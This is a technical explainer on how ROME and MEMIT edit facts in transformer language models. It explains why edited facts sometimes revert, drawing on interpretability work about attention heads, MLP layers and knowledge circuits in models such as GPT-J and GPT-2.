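# Attention heads and other recall paths that bring original facts back after MLP edits

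## How an MLP edit replaces a fact

Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Two of the best-known methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), rewrite a small share of the model's weights so that a prompt produces a different answer. Researchers treat a fact as a triple. In "the capital of France is Paris", France is the subject, "capital" is the relation, and Paris is the original answer, written o. An edit replaces o with a new answer, o*, such as Lyon.

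An edited model does not always keep giving the new answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a LLaMA3-8B-Instruct model edited to complete "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the same prompt, the edited model answers Biden again. They call this superficial editing. The plainer word reversion covers any case in which an edited model gives the original answer again.

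### Where an answer's score comes from

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for each token position. These states pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that many editing papers use. Each layer adds something to the state it receives. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, write the step at layer l and position i as

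`h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)`

where a is the output of the layer's attention and m the output of its MLP layer, the feed-forward block that some papers call FFN. The running total h is the residual stream.

Only attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes weights over the current token and the tokens before it, then copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. A layer has many heads, and their outputs add up to the attention output *a*. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

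The model predicts the next word from the last position of the prompt. It multiplies the final state there by an output matrix with one row for each word in the vocabulary, which gives each word a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Since the final state is a sum, the score of an answer is a sum too:

`score(o) ≈ w_o·h(0) + Σ w_o·a(l) + Σ w_o·m(l)`

Here w_o is the row for o, h(0) is the initial embedding of the last token, and the sums run over all layers. The equality is approximate because most models rescale the final state before reading it out. The terms also depend on one another, because the input to a head in layer 20 includes the outputs of layers 1 to 19. The sum therefore shows which components contributed to the score at the last position, but not where the information they contributed came from.

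ROME and MEMIT act at the last subject token ("States" in the presidential prompt), but the model predicts the answer at the last position ("is"). Attention heads in later layers have to carry what the edited layer writes at "States" into the sum for "is".

### MLP layers as key-value memory

ROME is based on the account of MLP layers in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Each row of the first matrix is a key, which responds to some pattern in the text so far. The matching row of the second matrix is a value, a vector that can raise the scores of certain words. The layer's output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responds.

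In a test of this idea, graduate students read the 25 stretches of training text that most activated each of 160 keys, sampled from the 65,536 in a 16-layer model. They found at least one recognizable pattern for every key. In the lower layers it was often just a shared last word, and in the upper layers it was more often a topic such as television shows. The evidence on values is thinner. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority. A typical input also activated hundreds of cells in each layer, so there is usually no single cell where an edit could find "Paris" and overwrite it.

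ROME treats the whole second matrix, W, as one memory that maps key vectors to value vectors. In an example from *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), the key stands for "United States", and the value encodes the relation "president of" together with its answer. This account may fit some model families better than others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers play a major role in storing facts in GPT-type models, while Qwen-based models store facts more in attention.

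### The ROME update

ROME changes W in one layer to a new matrix W':

`W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)`

- k* is the key for the subject, meaning the vector that W multiplies when the model processes the last subject token. ROME averages it over 50 short random texts placed before the subject's name.
- v* is the output that the layer should now give for that key. An optimizer searches for a vector that makes the model predict o* after the edit prompt, again with random texts in front, and pays a penalty if the vector changes what the model predicts after "[subject] is a".
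- C is a matrix of statistics on the keys that occur in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse plays down the directions that many keys share.

The formula solves a least-squares problem. Of all matrices that return v* for k*, W' fits the existing key-value pairs best. Multiplying both sides by k* reduces the fraction to v* − Wk*, so the layer returns exactly v*.

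For any other key k, the same algebra gives

`W'k = Wk + β(k)·(v* − Wk*),  with β(k) = kᵀC⁻¹k* / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*`

The edited layer outputs its old value plus a fixed vector multiplied by β, which measures how well the current key matches the edited key k*. β is 1 for k* and should be near 0 for unrelated subjects. If a new context lowers β to 0.4 while the old weights still return about the same old value, the output is 60% old and 40% new.

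Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, reach the same conclusion in general form, that editing adds a counterweight to the stored knowledge and does not replace it. Their proof assumes an ideal edit that leaves all other stored pairs unchanged, and they concede that real edits fall short of this. They also measured how closely the keys from altered prompts match the original key in LLaMA-2, using 100 cases and a scale where the original key scores 1.0. Rephrasing the subject ("Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia") or shuffling its tokens generally lowered the match to below 0.4. Adding a long stretch of unrelated text before the prompt lowered it less, but scores still ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

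The key at the last subject token depends only on the subject's name and the text before it, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The question about Joe Biden comes before "United States" in the edit prompt, so it can shift the key.

The choice of layer also matters. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, applied ROME to GPT-J at several depths and tested the edited facts with reworded prompts. In one set of 240 edits, accuracy fell from 92.5% for edits at layer 5 to 31.7% at layer 20. They suspect that keys for differently worded prompts become less similar in higher layers. According to *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), the original ROME code also mixed two kinds of key vector where the derivation has only one. Using the averaged key throughout made edits generalize better but work slightly less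 well on the edit prompt itself.

ROME changes only W, leaving the attention weights, the MLP layer's first matrix and every other layer as they were. Components above the edit receive a different input at the subject, so their outputs can change. But if some of them produced "Biden" from other tokens before the edit, the weights they used are unchanged. Meng and colleagues chose the last subject token because their tracing experiments suggested that attention gathers the subject's name there, middle MLP layers add its attributes, and later attention copies the required attribute to the last position. Editing that one site is enough only if little of the recall takes another route.

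### How MEMIT spreads the change

MEMIT divides the change among several consecutive MLP layers and handles many facts at once. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) edits layers 5 to 10 of a LLaMA model. In GPT-J, MEMIT first uses an optimizer to find, for each fact, the hidden state z at the last subject token of layer 8 that would make the model predict o*. It then edits the layers from the bottom up, each closing part of the gap between z and the current hidden state. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, so the shares are about equal. After each edit, MEMIT recomputes the hidden states, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

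Within a layer the update is

`Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹`

where K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, R the differences between the desired outputs and the current ones, and C₀ the statistics of ordinary keys, multiplied by a factor that sets how much the old memories count against the new. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the difference from ROME as one of strictness. ROME imposes the new fact as an equation that W' must satisfy, while MEMIT only minimizes the error on it, which is what allows a single formula to cover a whole batch. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT still gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edit prompts, against 21.0% for ROME applied one fact at a time.

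MEMIT resembles ROME in the ways that matter for reversion. It adds its change to the old weights, and the change takes effect through keys at the last subject token. In GPT-J, it leaves 22 of the 28 MLP layers and all the attention weights unchanged.

### Tools and scores

Researchers mostly use three techniques to find where a returning answer comes from. One is ablation, which removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero. If the probability of "Biden" drops when they ablate one late attention head, the answer depended on that head in that prompt. The head doesn't necessarily store the fact, since it may only pass on what an earlier layer wrote. Part of the drop can also be damage from the zero itself, because the rest of the network never had to work with a zero there during training.

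Patching replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the state from another run. Xie and colleagues run the edited model on the plain prompt and again with the question in front, then insert a hidden state from the second run into the first to see whether it brings back the old answer. Causal tracing, the patching method in the ROME paper, adds noise to the subject's tokens, restores one clean state and measures how much of the original answer's probability returns. A hidden state contains the sum of what the layers below have added, so patching a whole state locates information by layer and position without identifying the component that wrote it.

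The logit lens decodes an internal state into words by multiplying it by the output matrix and applying the softmax, as if it were the final state. This shows which answer is most probable at that point. The method assumes that intermediate layers represent words the same way the last layer does, which is doubtful in early layers. Geva and colleagues applied the same projection to the value vectors of a 16-layer model and found that, in layers 1 to 10, the results almost never matched the words that followed. A weak signal for an answer in an early layer may therefore mean either that the answer is absent or that the lens cannot decode it yet.

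Editing papers judge an edit by three standard scores. On CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, the definitions are these:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which o* is more probable than o on the edit prompt.
- Generalization is the same share on paraphrases of that prompt.
- Specificity, which some papers call locality, is the share of prompts about similar subjects, for which o is still the right answer, where the edited model continues to prefer o to o*.

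In GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% on efficacy, 99.1% on generalization and 78.9% on specificity, compared with 83.0% specificity for the unedited model. Efficacy and generalization only measure whether the edited model gives the new answer o* a higher probability than the original answer o, so an edit can succeed on both while the model prefers a third word. The standard prompts also don't mention the original answer before asking for the fact, so an edit can pass these tests and still fail on prompts that do.

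### Two explanations for a reversion

For "Biden" to return, its score at the last position has to exceed that of "Trump". A crude formula for the difference is

`score(o*) − score(o) ≈ β·E − U`

where E is the advantage that the edit gives the new answer when the key matches fully, and U is the advantage that the rest of the model gives the original one. Layers interact, so the two terms are not really separate, but the formula shows what is in dispute. Does the original answer return because another path still carries it, so that U is large in the new context? Or does it return because the edit's own signal, β·E, has become too weak there?

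A weak edit signal has two competing explanations. The first is a mismatched key. The new context moves the activation at the last subject token away from k*, so β falls and only part of the change is applied. The second is an overfitted value. The key still matches, but the optimizer fitted v* to the edit prompt, so v* favours o* only in similar prompts and E falls.

Neither of them requires a second recall path. If β drops to zero, the edited layer gives its old output, and the original answer can come back from the same weights that ROME edited. A reversion alone is therefore no evidence that attention heads or unedited layers hold the fact independently. The causes can also combine. Xie and colleagues hypothesize both that the added text hinders the build-up of the new answer at the last subject token and that attention in later layers brings the original answer to the last position.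 Their presidential example is harder to interpret because the question contains the name "Biden", which a head could copy from the prompt without recalling anything from the weights.

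## Tracing recall in unedited models

Recall paths that an MLP edit misses would already exist before the edit, so much of the evidence comes from ablation, patching and similar tests on unedited models.

### Where information enters the last position

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives an account of recall that later papers treat as standard. It used prompts from CounterFact that a true fact completes, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". Geva and colleagues kept only the prompts that each model answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and 1,199 for GPT-J.

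Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues blocked it and looked for the layers where this hurt the model's predictions. Their method, attention knockout, sets a head's score for one token to minus infinity, so that the token's attention weight becomes zero and the head takes nothing from it. They did this for every head in a band of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and only for attention from the last position. They then moved the band up through the model. Unlike causal tracing, which tests where information sits, this method tests where it moves.

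Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation tokens, which here means every token outside the subject, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position in earlier layers than information about the subject, even in prompts where the relation comes after the subject.

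These drops are somewhat overstated, because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt in GPT-like models hurts the prediction whatever that token is, and in many prompts the first token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. For the relation tokens in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, a steady drop of about 20% shrank to less than 5%. The two peaks remained in both models, but the relation path (the flow of information from the relation tokens to the last position) looks narrower.

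Knockout can also miss information that has already moved to another token in a lower layer, which is why several layers are blocked at once. With a one-layer band, blocking the relation tokens in GPT-2 XL made no noticeable difference, which suggests that the relation travels through several layers and that no single one is essential.

Another test in GPT-2 XL blocked attention from the last position to different tokens of the subject's name. The prediction usually survived when the last position could attend to only the last token of the name, but it typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability when that token was among those blocked. This supports editing at the last subject token, as ROME and MEMIT do, at least for information that comes directly from the subject.

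Evidence from other and newer models is thinner. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) repeated the experiment on Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which are state-space models rather than transformers, and again found a marked drop after blocking the subject tokens in the later middle layers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the size of what attention carries from the subject to the last position in LLaMA-3-8B and found it large in the middle layers. It was just as large for wrong answers that draw on knowledge of the subject, so a strong flow from the subject does not guarantee a correct fact.

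In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify the relation from what each attention head adds just before the answer. The classifiers picked the right relation out of five about 90% of the time in three LLaMA-3 models and one Qwen3 model. When the input contained only what the heads bring from the last token of the subject, accuracy fell to about 65%. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from other tokens. However, a classifier can only show that information is present, not that the model uses it.

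### Enrichment, propagation and extraction

Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to decode the last subject token's state at each layer, to see what it contains when the last position attends to it. They define the attributes rate as the share of the top 50 decoded words that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This rate rises through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top words include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

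They then zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive layers at that token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing early MLP layers cut the rate by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention. This build-up of attributes at the subject token is subject enrichment, the first of three steps in their account. When the subject comes before the relation, enrichment cannot depend on the question. The state at "France" is the same whether the question is about the capital or the currency, so it has to hold many facts at once.

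Relation propagation is the step in which the relation tokens send their information to the last position. In the final step, attribute extraction, the last position attends to the enriched subject and takes out the one attribute that the relation calls for. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top word in a layer's output at the last position was also the model's final answer:

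| Share of prompts with at least one extraction | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| By attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| By MLP layers | 31.3% | 41.0% |
| By attention, with subject tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |

The same prompt can count in both the attention and MLP rows, so the two figures need not add up to 100%. They add up to almost 100% in GPT-2 XL and to more than 100% in GPT-J. Attention is the more common source of the answer, but MLP layers at the last position also produce it in a large minority of prompts. An edit at the subject changes none of these layers' weights.

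The attention figure does not fall to zero when the subject is blocked. Some subject information may have passed through other tokens, or the relation alone may have allowed a lucky guess. Allowing the last position to attend only to itself and the last subject token gave 44.4% in GPT-2 XL, so extraction also benefits from the rest of the prompt.

Extraction involves more than copying the most prominent word from the subject. When attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the decoded state of the last subject token. Enrichment still matters, because giving later attention layers the subject's state from an early layer, before most of the enrichment, lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%.

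On this account, an MLP edit in the early or middle layers should work well because it changes the subject's enriched state before the upper-layer extraction heads read it. MEMIT's edits to layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J fall in this range. The extraction heads, which read an attribute from the subject and write it at the last position, would then carry the edit to the answer. This only holds for heads that pass on the information in the subject's state.

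### Heads that encode facts in their own weights

Some heads appear to add the answer themselves. A head has two matrices that set its attention weights and two others, the value and output matrices, that determine what it adds once it attends to a token. Multiplying the value matrix by the output matrix gives a single matrix, W_VO. To read it, Geva and colleagues expressed it in terms of words:

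`G = Eᵀ W_VO E`

E is the embedding matrix, with one vector for each word in the vocabulary. Each row of G stands for a token that the head may attend to, and each column for a word that the head may promote. A high entry in row "iPod" and column "Apple" means that the head promotes "Apple" when it attends to "iPod". G can be computed from the weights alone.

In 30.2% of extractions by attention in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its top ten words for at least one token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings from subject to answer were spread over 150 of the model's 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their strongest mappings included hundreds of pairs such as Helsinki and Finnish, or Chicago and Illinois.

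As the paper acknowledges, G only approximates what the head does, because in a real run the head receives the enriched state from the layer below and not the plain embedding of a word. Some of the pairs also look more like guesses from the form of a name than stored facts. One head links "Sven" to Swedish and Norwegian, and another links the "van" in "Philippus van Limborch" to Amsterdam. This difference may not matter much for an edit, because a head with such a mapping still favours the original answer if the name suggests it.

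An MLP edit at "iPod Classic" adds a vector to the state at the last subject token. The rest of the state remains, including whatever attention gathered from the word "iPod", and the head still multiplies it by the same W_VO. A head that maps "iPod" to "Apple" could therefore keep raising the score of "Apple" after an edit that names another company. This is an inference from the weights, because the experiment included no edited models.

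In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". They replaced each head's contribution to the final state with its average over prompts about other countries. L9H8 (layer 9, head 8) and L10H0 mattered most for the right capital. Both attend mainly to the country and copy its name to the last position.

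L9H8 also maps countries to capitals in its own weights, since its value and output matrices yield some correct capitals even from the plain embedding of the country's name. L10H0 has no such mapping, and Lv and colleagues say it amplifies L9H8 or whatever answer is already strong. The capital first overtakes the country in layer 10, after that layer's MLP adds a vector that pushes the state away from the country's name and towards the capital's.

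That MLP layer acts at the last position, on a name that attention has just delivered. If "France" can reach that position as a name and become "Paris" only there, part of the recall bypasses the place where ROME and MEMIT write. This case is a weak basis for generalizing, because GPT-2 small gave the right capital a probability of only 5.5% on these prompts, and the logit lens showed neither country nor capital in the output of the layer 10 MLP. Lv and colleagues found that MLP's effect only by comparing directions in the state.

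### Contributions that add up

The three-step account describes a single chain from subject to answer, whereas *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) describes several parallel mechanisms that each raise the right answer's score a little. The study mainly used Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 106 handwritten prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering 10 relations.

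Their method starts from the sum of contributions at the last position and splits each head's term further, by the token that the head read from. Leaving out the final rescaling, one head's contribution to the score of an answer o is

`Σ α_k · (w_o · W_VO h_k)`

where k runs over the tokens of the prompt, α_k is the attention weight on token k, h_k the state there, and w_o the output row for o. The sum separates into a part from the subject tokens and a part from the relation tokens. Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if the subject part is on average more than ten times the relation part, and a relation head if the ratio runs the other way. Everything in between is a mixed head. They admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary, and a head can change type from one relation to another.

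- Subject heads raise attributes of the subject, whatever the question. One head reads "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" even when the prompt asks which country he is from.
- Relation heads raise many answers of the right type. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the strongest relation head ranked England and the Netherlands above France.
- Mixed heads do both. One of them raised "Italy" for the Colosseum by 0.96 through the subject tokens and by 0.30 through the relation tokens. For the Taj Mahal, the same head raised "India" through the relation tokens only slightly more than "Pakistan" (0.25 against 0.22), but strongly through the subject (0.86).
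- MLP layers at the last position mostly behave like relation heads and raise a whole category.

Across the whole set of prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, excluding a few components that lowered it. To test each mechanism, Chughtai and colleagues cut its direct path to the output and measured the increase in loss, the training penalty for giving the right word a low probability. They avoided ordinary ablation because later layers can compensate for a missing component, an effect known as self-repair. Every cut raised the loss. For "is in the country of", loss rose by 250% when the subject heads' path was cut and by 710% when the relation heads' path was cut. For "plays the sport of", it rose by 17% and 254%, respectively.

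Relation heads matter more than subject heads for loss, even though they don't favour the right answer, because loss depends on the whole vocabulary and removing them takes away much of the model's push towards naming a country at all. Recovering an edited fact depends on a narrower comparison, between the original answer and the new one. If an edit replaces Paris with Lyon as the capital of France, a head that raises cities in general helps both answers. Such a head doesn't store the fact that Paris is the capital and can't bring it back by itself. Subject heads and mixed heads can, because what they write depends on the subject.

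This is only partly true. Relation heads score some answers higher than others, and these differences hardly change from one subject to the next. A head that always scores Paris above Lyon gives Paris a small constant advantage, whatever the edit. Chughtai and colleagues also swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different subjects. This did not lower average performance on sports prompts, and on country prompts it only slightly reduced the right answer's lead.

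In Pythia-6.9b, a larger model of the same family, relation heads often favoured the correct answer even though they attended only to the relation tokens. One of them favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, this head went back to favouring the same sports for every player, so information about the subject had first travelled to the relation tokens. In such a model, the relation path may also carry the original answer. How much of it survives an edit would depend on whether the information moved out of the subject tokens before or after the edited layer.

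### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that someone has edited a model so that the capital of France is Lyon. All the numbers here are made up to show how the sum works. On the plain prompt "The capital of France is", the contributions to the two scores might look like this:

| Contribution at the last position | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Relation heads | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| MLP layers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
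| Heads that read the edited state at "France" | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| One head with its own France–Paris mapping | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 8.8 |

Lyon's logit is 1.3 higher than Paris's. If all other words have negligible probability, Lyon's probability is about 79%, and the edit passes a standard efficacy test. Yet the head with the France–Paris mapping still adds 1.5 to Paris's logit.

If text placed before the prompt doubles this head's attention weight on "France" from 0.3 to 0.6, the head's contribution to Paris doubles to 3.0, and Paris wins by 9.0 to 8.8. The edit has not weakened, since the heads that read the edited state still favor Lyon by 3.0. Attention weights do vary with the prompt in practice. In Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues found one subject head that attends more strongly to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city.

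Doubling the relation heads instead would raise Paris to 10.5 and Lyon to 11.6. Lyon would still win by 1.1, because the change adds almost the same amount to both.

The same reversion can happen even if no other path grows stronger. In the formula from the previous section, E is 3.0 here and U is 1.7 (1.5 from the one head and 0.2 from the relation heads). If the new context changed the key at "France" so that β fell from 1 to 0.4, the edit's advantage would shrink to 1.2 and Paris would lead by 0.5. Telling the two cases apart requires a measurement inside the edited model, such as ablating heads. An edit with a larger margin, such as 6 on the plain prompt, would survive every change described here.

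### Early attention and extraction heads

In the work described so far, attention matters mainly at the last position, but it may also help build the subject's state. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared attention with MLP layers at the last subject token in 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly completed CounterFact prompts per model.

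In causal tracing, the early MLP layers had the strongest effect in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model distilled into the same architecture, early attention had a stronger effect, concentrated around the fourth layer.

A knockout test, which removed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token, gave consistent results. It measured a looser version of the attributes rate that also counts words only close in meaning to those from Wikipedia. Removing early attention caused a large drop in this rate in the Qwen-based models, while removing early MLP layers did so in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B.

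A third test pointed the other way. It restores the subject's clean state but leaves one kind of component in its noisy state, to measure how much of the recovery depends on that component. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, doing this to the most concentrated attention layers removed 8% of the recovery, compared with 84% for MLP layers. The paper attributes this result to the method, on the grounds that information can get around a blocked attention layer by other routes. That is possible, but early attention may also supply something that MLP layers need to look up the fact. Attention would then be necessary even though the fact is stored elsewhere.

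The contrast between model families stayed the same with 100 single-token subjects, which suggests that the effect doesn't come simply from assembling multi-token names. MLP layer size, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary didn't explain the contrast either.

The pattern has exceptions. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed a clear drop when early attention was missing, GPT-2 Large relied partly on early attention in the tracing test, and one distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave inconsistent results. In several Qwen models, tracing found contributions from both attention and MLP layers. The safer conclusion is that early attention contributes more in Qwen-based models than in most GPT and LLaMA models, not that Qwen keeps its facts in attention.

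Early attention acts in the first layers at the subject tokens, where it helps form the state that later layers read. Extraction heads are attention heads in the upper layers that write at the last position. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows the same separation in a type of model that fills in masked words and does not write strictly from left to right. With 194 prompts, restoring attention at the subject mattered most at layer 0. The information then stayed at the subject for most of the model's layers and moved to the masked answer position only in layers 25 to 28.

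An MLP edit interacts differently with early attention and extraction heads. Early attention mostly comes before the edited layer, so it shapes the key that the edit has to match. Anything it writes about the fact itself stays in the residual stream beside the edit. Extraction heads come after the edit and read the old and new information together. Some editing methods target early attention for this reason, and their results provide little evidence about extraction heads.

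### Limits of tracing without an edit

None of these experiments edited a fact, so they can identify paths that might bring the original answer back after an edit, but they cannot show that any path does. A head that adds 1.5 to the score for Paris in an unedited model may add less after an edit, because the edit changes the head's input at the subject. Self-repair could also change how much later layers contribute to the answer, because they respond to the output of earlier layers.

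The models are mostly small, and several are old. Geva and colleagues used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and most of the detail on types of head comes from a single model with 2.8 billion parameters. The largest model in the comparison of model families has 14 billion. Pythia-6.9b did not follow the pattern found in the smaller Pythia model, so there is little reason to expect the same division of roles in much larger models.

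The prompts are also easy, since they are short, the model already answers them correctly, and the answer is usually a common word such as a country, city or sport. Chughtai and colleagues left out answers that the model could copy from the prompt, which keeps copying from confounding their results but excludes a likely cause of reversion in longer texts. They also warn that splitting a head's output by token may mislead in long prompts, where information can move to intermediate tokens first.

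Like ablation, blocking a path shows that the model uses it, but not that it stores the fact. Suppose blocking attention from the last position to "France" removes the answer "Paris". The fact could have come from early MLP layers that added information to the hidden state at "France", from the weights of the attention head that read that state, or from a late MLP layer that turned the country's name into its capital. An edit to early MLP layers replaces only the contribution from those layers. Work on knowledge circuits aims to separate these cases by looking for a set of heads and MLP layers that suffices to produce a given fact.

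## Circuit discovery and redundancy

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built knowledge circuits for GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and looked at how an edit changes them. These circuits consist of attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them. A circuit that covered every path from subject to answer would show which paths an MLP edit leaves unchanged, but the way the method selects connections makes a circuit that complete unlikely.

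### How the method selects connections

Yao and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the input embedding, every attention head, every MLP layer and the output. Each component reads the residual stream, so an edge runs from every node to every later one, except between heads in the same layer. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16 heads, which gives 410 nodes and about 81,000 edges.

For a fact with subject s, relation r and answer o, the method removes one edge at a time and runs the model again. To remove an edge, it replaces one component's contribution to the input of one later component with zero and leaves that component's other connections in place. The score of an edge e is

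`S(e) = log p(o | s, r) − log p(o | s, r, with e removed)`

If an edge's score is below a threshold τ, the method leaves it out of the circuit while testing the remaining edges. Yao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. At 0.01, an edge stays in the circuit only if the answer loses at least about 1% of its probability when the edge is removed. The search took one to two days for each relation in GPT-2 medium.

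Because the score S uses log probabilities, the same contribution gets a lower score when the model is confident. Suppose an edge adds 1.0 to the answer's logit. If the model gives the answer a probability of 10%, removing the edge cuts this to about 4%, and S is 0.93. If the probability starts at 99%, it falls only to about 97%, and S is 0.017, so a threshold of 0.02 would discard the edge. The circuits found for the best-known facts can therefore omit real paths.

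The rule also discards every edge that works against the right answer, since such edges have negative scores. The circuit contains only parts that help o, so it may behave differently from the full model.

### How much the circuits reproduce

Yao and colleagues built circuits for 14 relations from facts that GPT-2 medium already knew, then ran each circuit alone. They measured Hit@10, the share of facts for which the right answer is among the model's ten most probable next tokens. On the facts used to build them, the circuits scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.98 for the full model. On held-out facts, they scored 0.47, compared with 0.44 for the full model. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on every relation.

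Yao and colleagues describe the circuits as less than 10% of the graph. They list edge counts from 92 to 573, which would be under 1% of the 81,000 edges counted above.

The averages hide a wide spread:

| Relation | Edges | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, held-out facts | Circuit, held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country's language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
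| Landmark's country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Person's native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Typical age for an occupation | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The capital-city circuit reproduced every fact used to build it and none of the held-out facts, but the full model also failed on the held-out capitals. This is odd because, according to the paper's appendix, GPT-2 medium has the correct answer in its top ten for all 24 capitals in the dataset. The same mismatch appears for the languages of countries, where the appendix also lists 24 out of 24. Each relation has so few facts that a handful of cases can change these scores a lot.

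The circuit beat the full model on several relations. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components holds the full model back. A more specific explanation is that the selection rule removes whatever pushes the right answer down. This is a drawback for studying reversion, because whether the original answer returns after an edit depends on what pushes it down as well as what pushes it up.

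Hit@10 is also a loose measure. After an edit, Paris and Lyon could both be among the ten most probable words, and the score would not show which ranks higher.

### Recall spread over many components

The circuits contain the kinds of head that tracing had already found. Yao and colleagues call them mover heads, relation heads and mixed heads. Mover heads carry information from the subject to the last position. Their main example is "The official language of France is", where "French" becomes the top word at the last position after the MLP in layer 17 of GPT-2 medium. That MLP reads from a relation head, L14H13, whose output favours words such as "language", and from a mover head, L14H7, which attends to "France". Two heads in layers 18 and 20 then raise the probability of "French" further.

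The output of L14H7 already contains "French", and the name "France" has almost no probability at the last position in any of these layers. Yao and colleagues conclude that the head extracts the answer from the subject's state. Lv and colleagues found a different route in GPT-2 small, where a late MLP layer turns the country's name into its capital. Two relations in two small models are too few to tell which route is more common.

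Several heads serve more than one relation. L21H12 appears in the circuits for the country of a city, the birthplace suggested by a name, and the language of a country. Changing such a head to remove one fact would probably disturb others.

In both GPT-2 models, the answer's rank improves gradually, and many layers of heads and MLPs contribute. In TinyLlama, it improves sharply within a few layers, and fewer late heads have a recognizable role. Yao and colleagues think the models' capacity for knowledge may explain the difference, but they leave this open. An MLP edit might miss fewer paths when recall is more concentrated, but they did not test that.

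### Circuits after a single edit

Yao and colleagues also edited the model in two ways, with ROME and with a fine-tuning method that trains one MLP layer on the new answer. In their example, the prompt is "Platform Controller Hub was created by" and the new answer is "Intel". Before the edit, "Intel" has almost no probability, and the mover head L15H3 attends to "controller" and copies that word to the last position. After the ROME edit, the same head writes "Intel", which becomes the top word by layer 15. ROME did not change the head's weights, so the new output comes from the edited state that the head reads.

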